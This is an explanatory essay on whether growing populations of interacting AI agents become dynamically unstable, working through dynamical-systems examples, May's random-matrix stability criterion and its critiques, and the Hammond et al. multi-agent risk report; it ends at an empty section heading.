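# Does a growing population of interacting AI agents become dynamically unstable?

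## What it means for a population of agents to be unstable

An AI agent is a program, today usually built on a language model, that chooses actions over many steps to carry out a task. When several agents work in the same market or on the same software project, each responds to the others' actions, and the group behaves in ways that nobody programmed into any single agent. The group may settle down, repeat a cycle, end in one of several quite different outcomes depending on how it began, or keep changing without ever repeating itself. Ecologists and game theorists were asking which of these to expect long before language models existed. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) put the question to AI researchers in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warning that chaotic behaviour can become the norm as the number of interacting agents grows.

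The warning is hard to judge without knowing the technical meanings of "chaotic" and "unstable", which are much narrower than the everyday ones.

### States, fixed points and small disturbances

The technical sense of "unstable" comes from dynamical systems theory. *Introduction to the Modeling and Analysis of Complex Systems* (Sayama, 2015) defines a dynamical system as one whose state is completely specified by a set of variables and whose behaviour follows predefined rules. For a population of agents, the state is the list of numbers that describes what every agent is doing at one moment, such as the prices that twenty selling agents are asking. The rules determine how the present state changes, either in steps (every agent moves once per round) or continuously.

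A fixed point is a state in which every agent, given what the others are doing, carries on as before. It is locally stable if the system returns to it after any sufficiently small disturbance. Whether it does depends on how a small change in each agent's state affects every agent's next move. With n agents and one number per agent, these effects fill a table of n rows and n columns, called the Jacobian matrix. This matrix usually determines whether the fixed point is stable, because the dynamics are approximately linear close to that point. A small disturbance then breaks up into separate patterns, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate, given by an eigenvalue of the matrix.

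### Two agents

Take two selling agents that watch each other's prices. Let x and y stand for how far each price lies above its usual level, so that x = y = 0 is the fixed point. An agent on its own drifts back to its usual price at rate 1; this is the damping. Each agent also follows the other's price, with strength a:

dx/dt = −x + a·y

dy/dt = −y + a·x

Adding the two equations shows that the sum x + y changes at the rate −1 + a, and subtracting them shows that the difference x − y changes at the rate −1 − a. These rates are the two eigenvalues. The first corresponds to both prices being high together, and the second to one price being high and the other equally low.

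With a = 0.5, the eigenvalues are −0.5 and −1.5, so both patterns die away and the fixed point is stable. With a = 1.5, they are +0.5 and −2.5. The gap between the two prices still closes, faster than before, but a joint rise now grows by about 65 per cent per unit of time. Each agent would settle if the other were removed, so the instability comes from their interaction.

Adding agents can make even this toy model unstable. If n agents all follow one another with strength a, the joint pattern grows at the rate −1 + (n − 1)a. At a = 0.5, two agents are stable, three are exactly on the boundary, and four are unstable, even though the original agents and the links between them haven't changed. Real influences vary in strength and sign, so the ecologist Robert May used random matrices for his stability criterion for large systems.

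In continuous time, the pair is stable for any value of a if the two agents' influences on each other have opposite signs. Suppose that the first agent follows the second, while the second does the opposite of the first, cutting its price when the first raises its own. The second equation becomes dy/dt = −y − a·x, and the eigenvalues become −1 + ia and −1 − ia, where i is the square root of −1. The imaginary part makes the disturbance rotate, passing from one agent to the other and back as it fades. Whether it fades depends only on the real part, which is −1 for every value of a.

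That last result depends on the agents reacting without delay. A system that moves in steps is stable when its spectral radius, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. Sayama converts a continuous-time model to one with steps by multiplying its matrix by the length of the step and then adding 1 to each diagonal entry, but cautions that the two models are analogous, not equivalent. With steps of length 1, the two agents that follow each other have eigenvalues a and −a, so the boundary stays at a = 1. The follower and the contrarian have eigenvalues ia and −ia, whose absolute value is a, so they now become unstable too when a exceeds 1. At a = 1.5, a deviation of 1 in the first agent's price becomes −1.5 in the second's, then −2.25 in the first's, then +3.375 in the second's, because each agent reacts to a price that the other has already changed. Shorter steps can prevent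 this. The same conversion shows that the pair is stable whenever the step is shorter than 2/(1 + a²), or about 0.6 for a = 1.5. Agents built on language models work in turns, reading and then acting, so the rule for steps will often apply to them.

### Where an unstable system goes

The eigenvalues describe how the system moves away from a fixed point, but they don't determine where it ends up. Taken literally, the equations above would send two prices to infinity. Real prices are limited, and what happens after the initial departure depends on the nonlinear part of the dynamics, which the Jacobian leaves out.

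A system that leaves one fixed point may settle at another or enter a limit cycle, a repeating loop of states that draws in the system from nearby. Many systems have several stable outcomes, a property called multistability, and which one they reach depends on history or chance. Sayama illustrates this with the equation dx/dt = r + x − x³, where r is some outside condition. For r near zero there are two stable fixed points, one low and one high. If r rises slowly from below, the system stays at the low point until r reaches about 0.4, then jumps to the high one. It returns to the low point only when r falls to about −0.4. A population of purchasing agents that has converged on one supplier could behave similarly, staying with that supplier long after the price advantage that drew it there has gone.

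Chaos is deterministic, bounded, non-repeating motion in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. In one of Sayama's examples, each new value of x is the old value plus 1.8 minus the old value squared. He starts one run at 0.1 and another at 0.100001. The two runs are nearly indistinguishable for the first several steps, but later they bear no resemblance to each other.

The Lyapunov exponent measures this separation. If two trajectories start a tiny distance ε apart, their distance after t steps is roughly ε·e^(λt), where λ, averaged over a long run, is the exponent. A positive value is the usual sign of chaos, and it limits how far ahead one can predict. With λ = 0.5 per round, an error of one part in a million grows to full size in about 28 rounds, and measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by fewer than five rounds. One also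 has to check that the motion stays bounded, because a price that runs off to infinity can separate from nearby trajectories just as fast.

Chaos in continuous time needs at least three variables, so two agents described by one variable each can cycle but cannot be chaotic. If the agents update in discrete steps, even a single variable can produce chaos.

### Games and learning

Much of the theory of interacting learners uses a different kind of state, taken from game theory. A game specifies the players, the actions open to each, and the payoff each player receives for every combination of actions. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins one unit from the second if the coins match and loses one if they differ. The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss. A player who always shows heads will soon lose to an attentive opponent,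 so it is better to use a mixed strategy, which is a set of probabilities over the available actions. If both players show heads half the time, each expects to break even, and neither can do better by changing only their own strategy. A set of strategies with this last property is called a Nash equilibrium. John Nash showed in 1950 that such equilibria exist in a very broad class of games.

A Nash equilibrium describes players' incentives, but players who start away from one often never reach it. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) proved that no adjustment rule that meets a minimal set of requirements is guaranteed to lead players to Nash equilibria in every game. They conclude that the equilibrium is a fundamentally incomplete description of what agents may do in the long run.

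Matching Pennies shows why. If the first player drifts towards heads, the second learns to show tails. The first then follows to tails, the second switches to heads, and the cycle repeats. The players behave like the follower and the contrarian, with probabilities in place of prices. In *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small neural networks on this game by trial and reward. They treated the networks' weights, which are the numbers adjusted in training, as the state of the system, and found that the pairs kept cycling.

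### Troubles of other kinds

The cycling in Matching Pennies does not harm the pair as a whole, because the two payoffs sum to zero every turn. A population can also be stable and do badly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. When Rudd-Jones and colleagues trained the same kind of agents on this game, most runs settled near mutual defection. This is a problem for anyone who wants the agents to cooperate, but it comes from the incentives, and making the system more stable would entrench it.

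Random noise is easy to mistake for instability. A language-model agent may answer the same question differently each time, because the program usually picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities. If ten pricing agents each add or subtract a random cent every round, the average price will keep jittering, but the system is stable because the price always returns to the same level. Researchers can distinguish noise from chaos by starting several copies of the system from the same state and several more from a slightly different one, then measuring how far apart the copies move. With noise alone, the copies differ by about as much as the noise adds, whereas in a chaotic system even a negligible gap grows until it is as large as the whole range of the system's behaviour.

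In practice, it can be hard to distinguish instability from the effects of noise. Rudd-Jones and colleagues describe "quasi-cycles", oscillations that noise sustains in a system that would otherwise come to rest. Their measurements also show that a single measure may not be enough to identify chaos. For Matching Pennies, they estimate a Lyapunov exponent of 0.039, which is clearly above zero. Their definitions list a positive exponent as evidence of chaos, but they interpret the result as cycling, in line with their other measures. Hammond and colleagues note that chaos has a rigorous definition only for deterministic systems. A report of chaos among agents with random outputs should therefore include a comparison against repeated runs from an identical start.

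A one-off failure is a disturbance, and stability concerns how the other agents respond to it. Suppose a purchasing agent misreads an invoice and orders a thousand chairs instead of a hundred. The population absorbs the mistake if a stock-keeping agent notices and cancels the order. It amplifies the mistake if the supplier's agent takes the order for a surge in demand and raises its prices, and other buyers' agents then rush to stock up before prices rise further.

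Failure to finish a task also reveals little about stability. Two coding agents may each wait for the other to submit its half of a program until the deadline passes. That system isn't changing, so it is at a fixed point, quite possibly a stable one. Conversely, a team can complete its task even though its internal messages drift somewhere different on every run. Most tests of agents report success rates, which are poor evidence of either stability or instability.

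### Agents that learn and agents that remember

Hammond and colleagues distinguish non-adaptive agents, whose strategies stay fixed, from adaptive agents, whose strategies change under a learning algorithm. The state of a non-adaptive system consists of the agents' actions and the condition of their environment, and adaptive agents add their strategies to that state. Nearly all the theory of instability in games concerns adaptive agents. An early example, *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derived equations for a group of learners that adjust by trial and reward, and found limit cycles and chaos when the learners' memories decay.

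Most agents built on language models fit neither description neatly. Their weights usually stay fixed while they work, so no learning algorithm is running in the ordinary sense. But they do adapt, through their context (the text in front of the model, including messages from other agents) and through notes that they save and reread. Sayama shows that a rule that depends on a finite stretch of the past can always be rewritten as one that depends only on the present, by adding variables to hold the memory. A population of fixed models with changing contexts is therefore also a dynamical system, with a very large state that includes everything the agents have written down.

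Loops of this kind can be unstable even without learning. Hammond and colleagues mention a 2023 demonstration by Fort that connected an OpenAI model that reads images to another that draws them, with each working from the other's output. The loop was stable or unstable depending on the initial input. The results on learning are harder to apply to language models, because they assume particular rules by which payoffs change strategies, and nobody has shown that a language model reading its own notes follows any of those rules. Clearing a language model's context also instantly erases a history that a trained network would keep in its weights.

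### The warning about advanced AI

This gap matters for the argument that Hammond and colleagues make. Their report, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, counts "destabilising dynamics" among seven factors that raise the risk from groups of advanced agents. They criticise the usual game-theoretic approach for focusing on which equilibria exist and whether those equilibria are desirable, and so missing what agents do when they never reach one.

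They start from the fact that guarantees for one learner can fail for several. Q-learning, a standard method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how good each action is, reliably finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions. When several agents with partly conflicting interests use it together, it can cycle forever. Even a cycle that is harmless in itself can undo something people relied on. Their example is the second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. Work by Paes Leme and others shows that automated bidders in such auctions may never converge on their true values, and the auction then loses the property its designers chose it for.

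Speed makes matters worse, because competition favours agents that act faster than their human overseers can. Growth may too, because new agents can abruptly shift a population from one kind of behaviour to another. The authors also claim that chaotic dynamics "can become the norm as the number of agents increases", citing three theoretical works, including *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*.

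The report stated in February 2025 that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had seen such dynamics in the frontier AI systems of the day. It added that research had mostly studied small, abstract games with simple learning algorithms, and it listed as an open problem whether chaos in idealised learning rules extends to the versions people actually use. The theory therefore shows that chaos is possible, and typical in some models, but applying this to populations of language-model agents is conjecture. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which also produced the report, still lists the effect of the number of agents as a question for future work on its course page *Large and Complex Systems of Agents*. Experiments on groups of language-model agents have since begun to provide direct evidence.

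## May's criterion for large random systems

Until about 1970, most ecologists expected a community with many species and many links between them to be more stable than a simple one. This view, which Dunne summarizes in *Diversity/Complexity/Stability* as "complexity begets stability", dates back to at least 1880. Eugene Odum and Charles Elton helped to establish it, and Robert MacArthur tried to make it precise. MacArthur (1955), in *Fluctuations of Animal Populations and a Measure of Community Stability*, called a community stable if an abnormal number of one species has little effect on the numbers of the others. For example, a surplus of mice has little effect on any one species if many kinds of predator share the extra mice and the mice eat many kinds of plant. MacArthur therefore based his measure of stability on the number and likelihood of the routes energy can take up the food web.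 A single chain scores zero, and a web with four equally likely routes scores log 4. He thought this might explain why animal numbers vary so much in the Arctic, where there are few species.

MacArthur required his measure to rise with the number of links instead of deriving that relationship from equations for how species respond to one another.

The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had come to the opposite conclusion through theory and experiments with his own machine, the homeostat. In 1970 he and Mark Gardner tested it on a computer, using small random networks of 4, 7 and 10 variables. Luboeinski, Claro and colleagues (2023) describe the set-up and repeat the simulations in *Stabilization through self-coupling in networks of small-world and scale-free topology*. Gardner and Ashby gave each variable its own damping, drawn at random between 0.1 and 1, so that it would have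 settled if left alone. They then added random interactions between the variables and counted how often the whole network was stable. Networks were stable less often as they added more of the possible interactions, and stability disappeared more abruptly in larger networks.

In a 1972 paper, Robert May showed mathematically that the drop in stability becomes a sharp threshold in large systems, and he gave a formula for the threshold.

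### The disk of eigenvalues

May assumed that the system has a fixed point. He did not specify the equations that produce it, because local stability depends only on the Jacobian at that point. He chose the Jacobian's entries at random.

For n selling agents like the two in the earlier example, every diagonal entry of the Jacobian is −d, where d is the damping, which May set to 1. Each off-diagonal entry is the direct effect of one agent on another. It is zero with probability 1 − C, and otherwise a random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ. C is the connectance, the fraction of possible pairs that affect each other directly, and σ is the interaction strength.

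Suppose d = 1, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.2. Each agent then responds directly to about a tenth of the others. When one of those others raises its price by a dollar, it typically pushes the agent's price up or down, with equal probability, by 20 cents per unit of time.

The random numbers represent an observer's ignorance of who affects whom, not random behavior by the agents. Once drawn, they stay fixed, and the system is deterministic.

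The eigenvalues of such a matrix are complex numbers, so one can plot them on a plane with the real part running horizontally and the imaginary part vertically. The fixed point is stable if every eigenvalue lies to the left of the vertical axis. Without interactions, all n of them sit on a single point, −d. The interactions spread them out, and for large n they fill a disk, centred at −d, whose radius is σ√(nC). A review, *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), relates this to a result in pure mathematics known as Girko's circular law. The right-hand edge of the disk lies at −d + σ√(nC), so the system is stable when

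σ√(nC) < d

or, solved for the number of agents, when n < d²/(σ²C). With the values above, the limit is 1/(0.04 × 0.1) = 250 agents. At n = 100 the radius is about 0.63, and even the slowest pattern of disturbance fades at a rate of roughly 0.37. At n = 400 the radius is 1.26, and the fastest-growing pattern gains about 30 per cent per unit of time. The 400 agents have the same damping as the 100, and each link is as weak as before.

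Chance affects whether any single matrix is stable, but it matters less as n grows. Under May's theorem, the probability of stability tends to 1 below the threshold and to 0 above it. May derived the theorem for very large systems, but it came within 30 per cent of Gardner and Ashby's results even for four variables.

### Why random effects add up as a square root

At the limit of 250, each agent has about 25 neighbours. If all 25 raised their prices by a dollar and all pushed the agent the same way, they would push with a strength of 25 × 0.2 = 5, and the damping of 1 would be hopeless against them. But some push up and others push down, and most of the effect cancels. A walker who takes 25 steps at random, forwards or backwards, typically ends up about five steps from the start, since five is the square root of 25. In the same way, 25 random pushes of 0.2 leave a net push of about 5 × 0.2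 = 1. (Variances add: 25 pushes with a variance of 0.04 have a total variance of 1, and hence a standard deviation of 1.)

If every agent is about a dollar away from its usual price, each receives a net push of about a dollar per unit of time, which is the amount the damping removes. The agents that receive those pushes pass them on through their own links, and the disturbance grows or shrinks by roughly the same factor each time. This is why the radius is σ√(nC). The square root comes from cancellation among the pushes, though a proof needs more care.

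It also means that a population approaches its limit slowly. Going from 250 agents to 1,000 only doubles the radius.

The effects can cancel this much only if they are independent of one another, and ecologists have disputed this and May's other assumptions ever since he published his result. The Allesina Lab, a theoretical ecology group, calls the result difficult to reconcile with "the staggering diversity observed in nature". In *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, which borrows May's title, Thorne (2026) revisits the argument without random matrices and rejects its broad conclusion.

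### Pairs that oppose or reinforce each other

May drew the effect of agent i on agent j independently of the effect of j on i. In real pairs the two effects are usually related, but this is easy to account for. They can have opposite signs, as when more rabbits lead to more foxes and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits. An AI agent that sends spam and one that filters it also have opposite effects on each other, because more spam leads to more filtering, and more filtering makes spam less worthwhile. The effects have the same sign when two agents imitate each other's prices, or when each backs off as the other advances.

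Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, kept May's set-up but drew the effects in pairs. In one kind of network, every pair is exploitative (predator and prey in their paper), so its two effects have opposite signs. In a second kind, the two effects in each pair have the same sign, with a random mixture of mutual benefit and competition. The individual effects come from the same distribution in all these networks, so rearranging the entries can turn one kind into another, and any difference in stability must come from the pairing.

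Reciprocity, τ, measures the pairing. It is the correlation between the effect of i on j and that of j on i, so it runs from −1 to +1, and May's case is τ = 0. In an earlier version of the paper, Allesina and Tang (2011) show how τ deforms the disk. It becomes an ellipse, with a radius along the real axis of σ√(nC)(1 + τ) and a radius along the imaginary axis of σ√(nC)(1 − τ). In continuous time only the real part decides stability, so the criterion becomes

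σ√(nC)(1 + τ) < d.

In the example, the limit rises from 250 agents to 1,000 when τ = −0.5 and falls to about 111 when τ = +0.5. These two limits differ by a factor of nine, although the populations have the same number of links and the same typical link strength.

The reason is that when agent i is disturbed, it pushes j, and j's response comes back to i multiplied by the product of the two effects. This response opposes the original disturbance if the effects have opposite signs and reinforces it if they have the same sign. Under May's assumptions, the responses from an agent's many neighbours cancel on average, but with non-zero τ they all tend to have the same sign. The follower and the contrarian of the earlier section are the extreme case, τ = −1. The ellipse then has no width, which is why the strength of their influence did not affect stability in continuous time. Allesina and Tang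 conclude that exploitative networks can be arbitrarily large and still stable if the pairs are coupled tightly enough.

Allesina and Tang checked the formulas by simulation. With effects drawn from a normal distribution, τ is about −0.64 for exploitative pairs and +0.64 for pairs of the same sign. For d = 1, C = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, the predicted limits are 302 species for exploitative pairs, 40 for unpaired effects and 14 for pairs of the same sign. They generated 1,000 matrices for each size they tried and took the limit as the largest size at which at least half were stable. The simulated limits were 314, 50 and 17. The predictions are a little too low for small systems, but the gap is smaller for larger ones. With σ halved, the predicted limit for unpaired effects is 160 and the simulated limit is 168.

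Reciprocity depends on the sizes of effects as well as their signs. In a purely competitive network every effect is negative, but one competitor in a pair may harm the other badly and suffer little in return. *Competitive hierarchies in bryozoan assemblages mitigate network instability* reports simulations of such networks, with 100 random matrices for each combination of size and connectance. Stability was more likely when strong effects were paired with weak ones and less likely when strong effects were paired with each other, as the formula predicts if one measures τ around the mean effect.

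Agents that take turns may not get the stability that exploitative pairs provide in continuous time. For steps of length 1 and d = 1, every eigenvalue of the matrix of effects, excluding damping, must have an absolute value below 1. The tall, narrow ellipse of eigenvalues for an exploitative population first breaks this condition at the top and bottom, where its radius is σ√(nC)(1 − τ). With τ = −0.5, this lowers the limit from 1,000 agents in continuous time to 111, the same as for τ = +0.5. Shorter steps help, as they did with two agents. A population of 500 with τ = −0.5 is stable in continuous time, unstable with steps of length 1, and stable again with steps shorter than a third of a unit. Applying this to language-model agents would require knowing how far each agent moves before it next looks at the others.

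### The outlier: everyone moving together

So far, agents' effects on one another have averaged zero. This probably isn't true of sellers who watch one another's prices, since a price rise by one usually makes it easier for the others to follow. Let μ, the mean interaction, be the average signed effect of one connected agent on another.

Suppose that all the agents raise their prices by a dollar at once. The random parts of the effects on any one agent still largely cancel, but the average parts all have the same sign, so nC neighbours together contribute nCμ. The collective rise therefore grows or fades at a rate of about −d + nCμ. Most other disturbances raise some prices and lower others, so the average effect cancels within them and barely changes their rates. The result is a disk of eigenvalues as before, plus one separate eigenvalue, the outlier, near −d + nCμ, which corresponds to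 all the agents moving in the same direction.

The earlier toy model, in which all agents follow one another equally, is the special case with σ = 0 and C = 1. Its disk shrinks to a point, so only the outlier can make the model unstable.

If μ is 0.05 in the running example and the other values stay the same, a neighbour's price rise of a dollar pushes an agent's price up by 5 cents on average, which is small beside the typical variation of 20 cents. The outlier reaches zero near n = 200, where each agent has 20 neighbours and 20 × 0.05 = 1. The edge of the disk is still below zero there, since 0.2 × √20 is about 0.89, which is less than 1. The outlier overtakes the disk because it grows in proportion to n, and the disk only in proportion to √n. Setting the two limits equal shows that the outlier crosses zero first whenever μ is greater than σ²/d, which is 0.04 here. An average effect that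 would be hard to notice in data on individual pairs can therefore determine whether the whole population is stable.

Baron's lecture notes, *Random matrix theory* (2026), derive the outlier's position more exactly. The outlier separates from the disk only when nCμ is greater than σ√(nC), which in the example happens at about n = 160. Reciprocity also shifts it, to −d + nCμ + τσ²/μ. With τ = −0.5 and μ = 0.05, the limit is about 280 agents. Exploitative pairing alone allowed 1,000, so a slight common tendency removes most of its benefit. Similarly, Allesina and Tang found that in networks where every effect is positive, the outlier alone sets the limit, and pairing strong effects with weak ones made no difference to stability.

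If μ is negative, the outlier eigenvalue moves left, away from instability, and in continuous time the collective movement fades faster than any agent would settle alone. If the agents update in discrete steps, however, they can overshoot. For example, at μ = −0.05 and steps of length 1, a population of more than about 200 agents that all find prices too high would cut them together, find them too low, and then raise them by more than they had cut.

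The two ways of losing stability produce different behavior. In Baron's simulations with τ = −0.5, the system begins to oscillate when the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, with different components rising and falling at different times. When the outlier crosses, the components move away from the fixed point together, exponentially. Someone monitoring only the average price would notice this shared drift at once but could easily miss the oscillations.

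The criterion does not determine what the system does after either crossing, but Baron describes one model where this is known. In a standard model of a network of neurons, the network passes from rest into chaos at the point given by the same formula, with an extra factor for how sharply each neuron responds.

### Count, strength and diversity

In the formulas for both the disk and the outlier, the number of agents n appears only multiplied by C, and nC is the average number of others that affect an agent directly. Baron points out, as May also noted, that stability depends on the number of interactions per species. If every selling agent always watches 20 others, σ√(nC) stays at 0.89 as the population grows, and the formula predicts no loss of stability. The formula becomes unreliable when each agent has links to only a tiny fraction of the population, and such sparse networks need a separate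 calculation. May's criterion therefore supports the warning by Hammond and colleagues about growing numbers of agents only if new agents also give existing ones more links, as they would on an open marketplace where every agent reads every listing.

Simulations by Luboeinski and colleagues gave a similar result. They increased the size of their networks from 100 nodes to as many as 1,500 while holding the average number of links per node roughly constant. One kind of network had mostly local links with a few shortcuts, and another had a few heavily connected hubs. When they strengthened the damping of all nodes together, the average damping needed for stability rose over this range by only about a quarter in the first kind and just over a third in the second, according to their fitted curves. When they let some nodes remain weakly damped, the required average grew almost as fast as the square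 root of the number of nodes.

Stability also depends on how evenly the links are spread among agents. For unpaired effects with zero mean, Baron's criterion multiplies the square of σ√(nC) by 1 + s², where s is the standard deviation of the number of links per agent divided by its average. If all agents in the example have 20 neighbours, the system is stable. If half have 10 and half have 30, the average is still 20, but s² is 0.25 and the system is at the stability boundary. May's paper gives an example in which grouping the links makes stability more likely. In Gardner and Ashby's computations, 12 species with 15 per cent of the possible links are practically never stable, but they are stable 35 per cent of the time when arranged as three separate groups of four, with the links inside the groups.

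Stability depends more on the strength of the effects than on the number of agents, because the limit on n is proportional to 1/σ². Doubling σ to 0.4 cuts the limit from 250 agents to about 62, while doubling the damping instead raises it to 1,000. Quite different populations can have the same σ. A σ of 0.2 could mean that every link has an effect of plus or minus 0.2, or that one link in 25 has an effect of plus or minus 1 and the rest have none. In a large system, this difference doesn't matter for May's unpaired effects, but Allesina and Tang show that it does for exploitative pairs, because a strong effect paired with a negligible one produces hardly any feedback. At the same σ, pairing therefore does much less to stabilise a population with many weak links, although ecologists had generally thought that weak links were stabilising.

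Ecologists often use "diversity" to mean the number of species, and in that sense May's result implies that diversity destabilises a system if connectance and interaction strength stay the same. For AI agents, the word more naturally refers to differences in strategy, meaning how differently the agents respond to the same situation, which no term in the formula measures. σ measures how much the effects of one agent on another vary from pair to pair. Suppose a thousand sellers run an identical pricing program, which raises its price when a rival's price rises and lowers it when a complementary product becomes more expensive. A printer seller would raise its price when other printer sellers raised theirs, but lower it when ink became more expensive. These effects differ widely in sign and size, so σ is large even though there is only one strategy. In contrast, ten programs written by different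 companies might all match half of any rival's price rise, each by its own method. Their strategies differ, but σ is close to zero and μ is 0.5, and the outlier eigenvalue makes the system unstable with as few as four sellers if every seller responds to all the others. Whether similar agents tend to have a larger μ, a smaller σ or both depends on how they behave, and May's theorem takes both values as given.

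## What the random-matrix argument leaves out

In May's formula, the number of agents, the strength of their links and their damping are separate quantities, so adding agents doesn't change the other two. May also assumed that the links are random, that the population is at a fixed point, and that nothing pushes it far from that point. Critics have objected to each of these assumptions. Some objections remove the limit on population size, while others mainly change how one would test for it.

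### Links that weaken as the population grows

In the running example, the limit of 250 agents assumes that σ stays at 0.2 as agents join. In that case, growing from 100 agents to 400, with each agent still linked to a tenth of the others, doubles the radius of the disk of eigenvalues from 0.63 to 1.26 and makes the population unstable. If σ instead falls in proportion to 1/√n, it drops to 0.1 at 400 agents and the radius stays at 0.63, so growth never makes the population unstable. If σ falls in proportion to 1/n, it drops to 0.05 and the radius shrinks to 0.32, so the larger population is further from instability.

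Theorists often adopt the 1/√n scaling for mathematical convenience, so its use is not evidence that real links weaken as n grows. *Nonlinearity-generated Resilience in Large Complex Systems* (Fedeli, Fyodorov and Ipsen, 2020) scales May's model this way to keep damping and interactions comparable as n grows, which removes n from the stability condition.

Limited attention is a better reason to expect weaker links. A language-model agent can read only so much text before it acts. If a selling agent reads every rival's price and follows the average, each rival's effect on it is proportional to 1/n. If it watches a fixed number of rivals instead, May's formula itself sets no limit on population size. May's limit applies only if an agent's total responsiveness grows with the number of agents. A program that starts a new copy of itself for every incoming message, and acts on all of them, could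 meet this condition, although a human trader could not. Crowding can also strengthen reactions, as it does in some models of congestion.

Limited attention gives less protection against all agents moving together. Suppose every agent follows the average price with strength a. Each link has a strength of about a/n, but all n links push in the same direction, so their sum stays near a. If a is greater than the damping, the population is unstable at any size. The 1/√n scaling gives even less protection, because the combined push grows with n. If μ is 0.05 at n = 100 and falls at the same rate as σ, the combined average push nCμ rises from 0.5 to 1 by n = 400, and the outlier eigenvalue reaches the stability boundary even though the disk has not grown.

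*Complexity–stability trade-off in empirical microbial ecosystems* estimates effective connectance for microbes living on the human body and in sponges. It finds lower effective connectance in communities with more species and attributes this to stability constraints. On that reading, May was right, and the large communities that exist today are the ones left after those with too many links collapsed. Jacquet, Archambault and Gravel (2016) analysed 116 food webs from around the world and found no association between stability and the number of species, connectance or interaction strength. The two results are compatible, because the surviving communities need not show the relationship between complexity and stability that eliminated the others. A newly deployed population of AI agents has not gone through this selection, so its designers could easily build one that exceeds May's stability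 limit.

### Testing one particular network

Food webs and markets are not random. May's defenders can only reply that many details of the distribution of effects don't matter in large systems, but the results on reciprocity showed that independence between the effects does. Thorne therefore drops the assumption of randomness and tests a single given Jacobian.

The method dates to Aleksandr Lyapunov's work of 1892. It involves finding a number V that measures how far the whole population is from its fixed point and that shrinks along every possible path. If such a V exists, the population must return to the fixed point. Thorne uses V = yᵀPy, where y is the list of deviations and P is a symmetric matrix of weights, chosen so that V is positive unless every deviation is zero. V shrinks along every path if JᵀP + PJ, where J is the Jacobian, has only negative eigenvalues. Such a P is called a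 certificate, and computers can search for one efficiently even in large systems.

Take the follower and the contrarian again, but let the follower react with strength 3 and the contrarian with strength 0.5:

dx/dt = −x + 3y

dy/dt = −y − 0.5x

The simplest choice weights the two deviations equally, so that V = x² + y². This V changes at the rate −2x² − 2y² + 5xy, which is positive when x = y = 1, so it does not certify stability. With V = 0.5x² + 3y² instead, the cross terms cancel and the rate is −x² − 6y², which equals −2V. The pair is therefore stable, and the weighted sum shrinks by a factor of e² per unit of time. Equal weights fail because the plain sum of squares can grow for a while before it dies away.

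Thorne's three certificates correspond to these steps. The first uses equal weights, so only the imbalance within each pair matters, and exactly opposite effects cancel however strong they are. It guarantees stability if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of imbalances is smaller than the damping of the most weakly damped agent. The second gives each agent its own weight, which can compensate for differences in scale, as above. The third adds a guaranteed rate of return to equilibrium. All three allow damping to differ between agents, unlike May's version.

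These tools are useful, but they weaken May's conclusion less than Thorne's opening suggests. If P is unrestricted, a certificate exists exactly when all the eigenvalues have negative real parts, so a large matrix drawn May's way with parameters above his limit will almost never have one. Thorne accepts that the approach does not negate May's result, and offers no data on whether certificates become harder to find as real communities grow. The method also requires knowing the network, which for 250 agents with 25 neighbours each means measuring 6,250 effects, whereas May needed only σ, C and the damping.

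### Many fixed points, few of them stable

May's equations are linear, so a disturbance can only die away or grow without end. Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2015), in *Nonlinear Analogue of the May-Wigner Instability Transition*, replaced the linear interactions with a smooth random function of the whole state:

dx/dt = −d·x + f(x)

They then counted the fixed points. The answer depends on the ratio m = d/(σ√n), which is above 1 exactly when May's criterion holds for a fully connected system. For large n, the average number of fixed points is 1 if m > 1. If m < 1, it grows roughly as

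exp(n·[(m² − 1)/2 − ln m]).

With m = 0.8 and no reciprocity, the full formula gives an average of about 100 fixed points for 100 agents and about 44 million for 400. May's threshold is therefore also where the system goes from having one fixed point to having many.

The population can settle at a fixed point only if that point is stable. Ben Arous, Fyodorov and Khoruzhenko (2020), in *Counting equilibria of large complex systems by instability index*, calculated the average number of stable fixed points. It depends on reciprocity τ, which in this model runs from 0 to 1. When τ = 1, the system behaves like a ball rolling downhill over rugged ground with many valleys where it can stop. For any smaller τ, a system just past the threshold has a huge number of fixed points, but the probability that even one is stable becomes exponentially small as n grows. Stronger interactions can then bring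 back large numbers of stable points, though they remain a tiny share of the total. This requires τ above about 0.86 at m = 0.8 and above about 0.65 at m = 0.5, and it never happens at τ = 0.

A population of weakly reciprocal agents that crosses the limit probably has no stable point to settle at, while a strongly reciprocal one may have a great many, and its history would determine which it reaches. Ben Arous and colleagues note that the lack of stable points is consistent with chaos but doesn't rule out stable cycles. At m = 0.8, a typical unstable point is unstable in only about 5 per cent of directions, so a population could linger near one for a long time and look settled.

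These counts are averages over many random systems, and a few exceptional systems can dominate them. Part of the calculation of stable points also depends on a conjecture about random matrices.

That model has only one fixed point below the threshold, so it is little help in judging how large a disturbance a stable population can take. Fedeli and colleagues built a different model to study this. They kept May's fixed point and added random interactions among three agents at a time, four, and so on. As long as the fixed point is stable, it has a "resilience gap" around it, a distance within which there are typically no other fixed points. Beyond that distance, their number grows exponentially with n. The gap shrinks to zero as the system approaches May's threshold.

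For one version of the model, their equations put the width of the gap between about 1.2 and 1.5 when damping is twice the disk's radius, and between about 0.4 and 0.6 when damping is only 1.1 times the radius. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared deviations. If 400 agents are each off by 0.05, the population is at a distance of 1, outside the narrower gap, although no single agent has moved far. A shock that reaches every agent at once, such as an update to a model they all use, could dislodge a population that passes every test that slightly disturbs one agent at a time.

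### Damping that depends on the crowd

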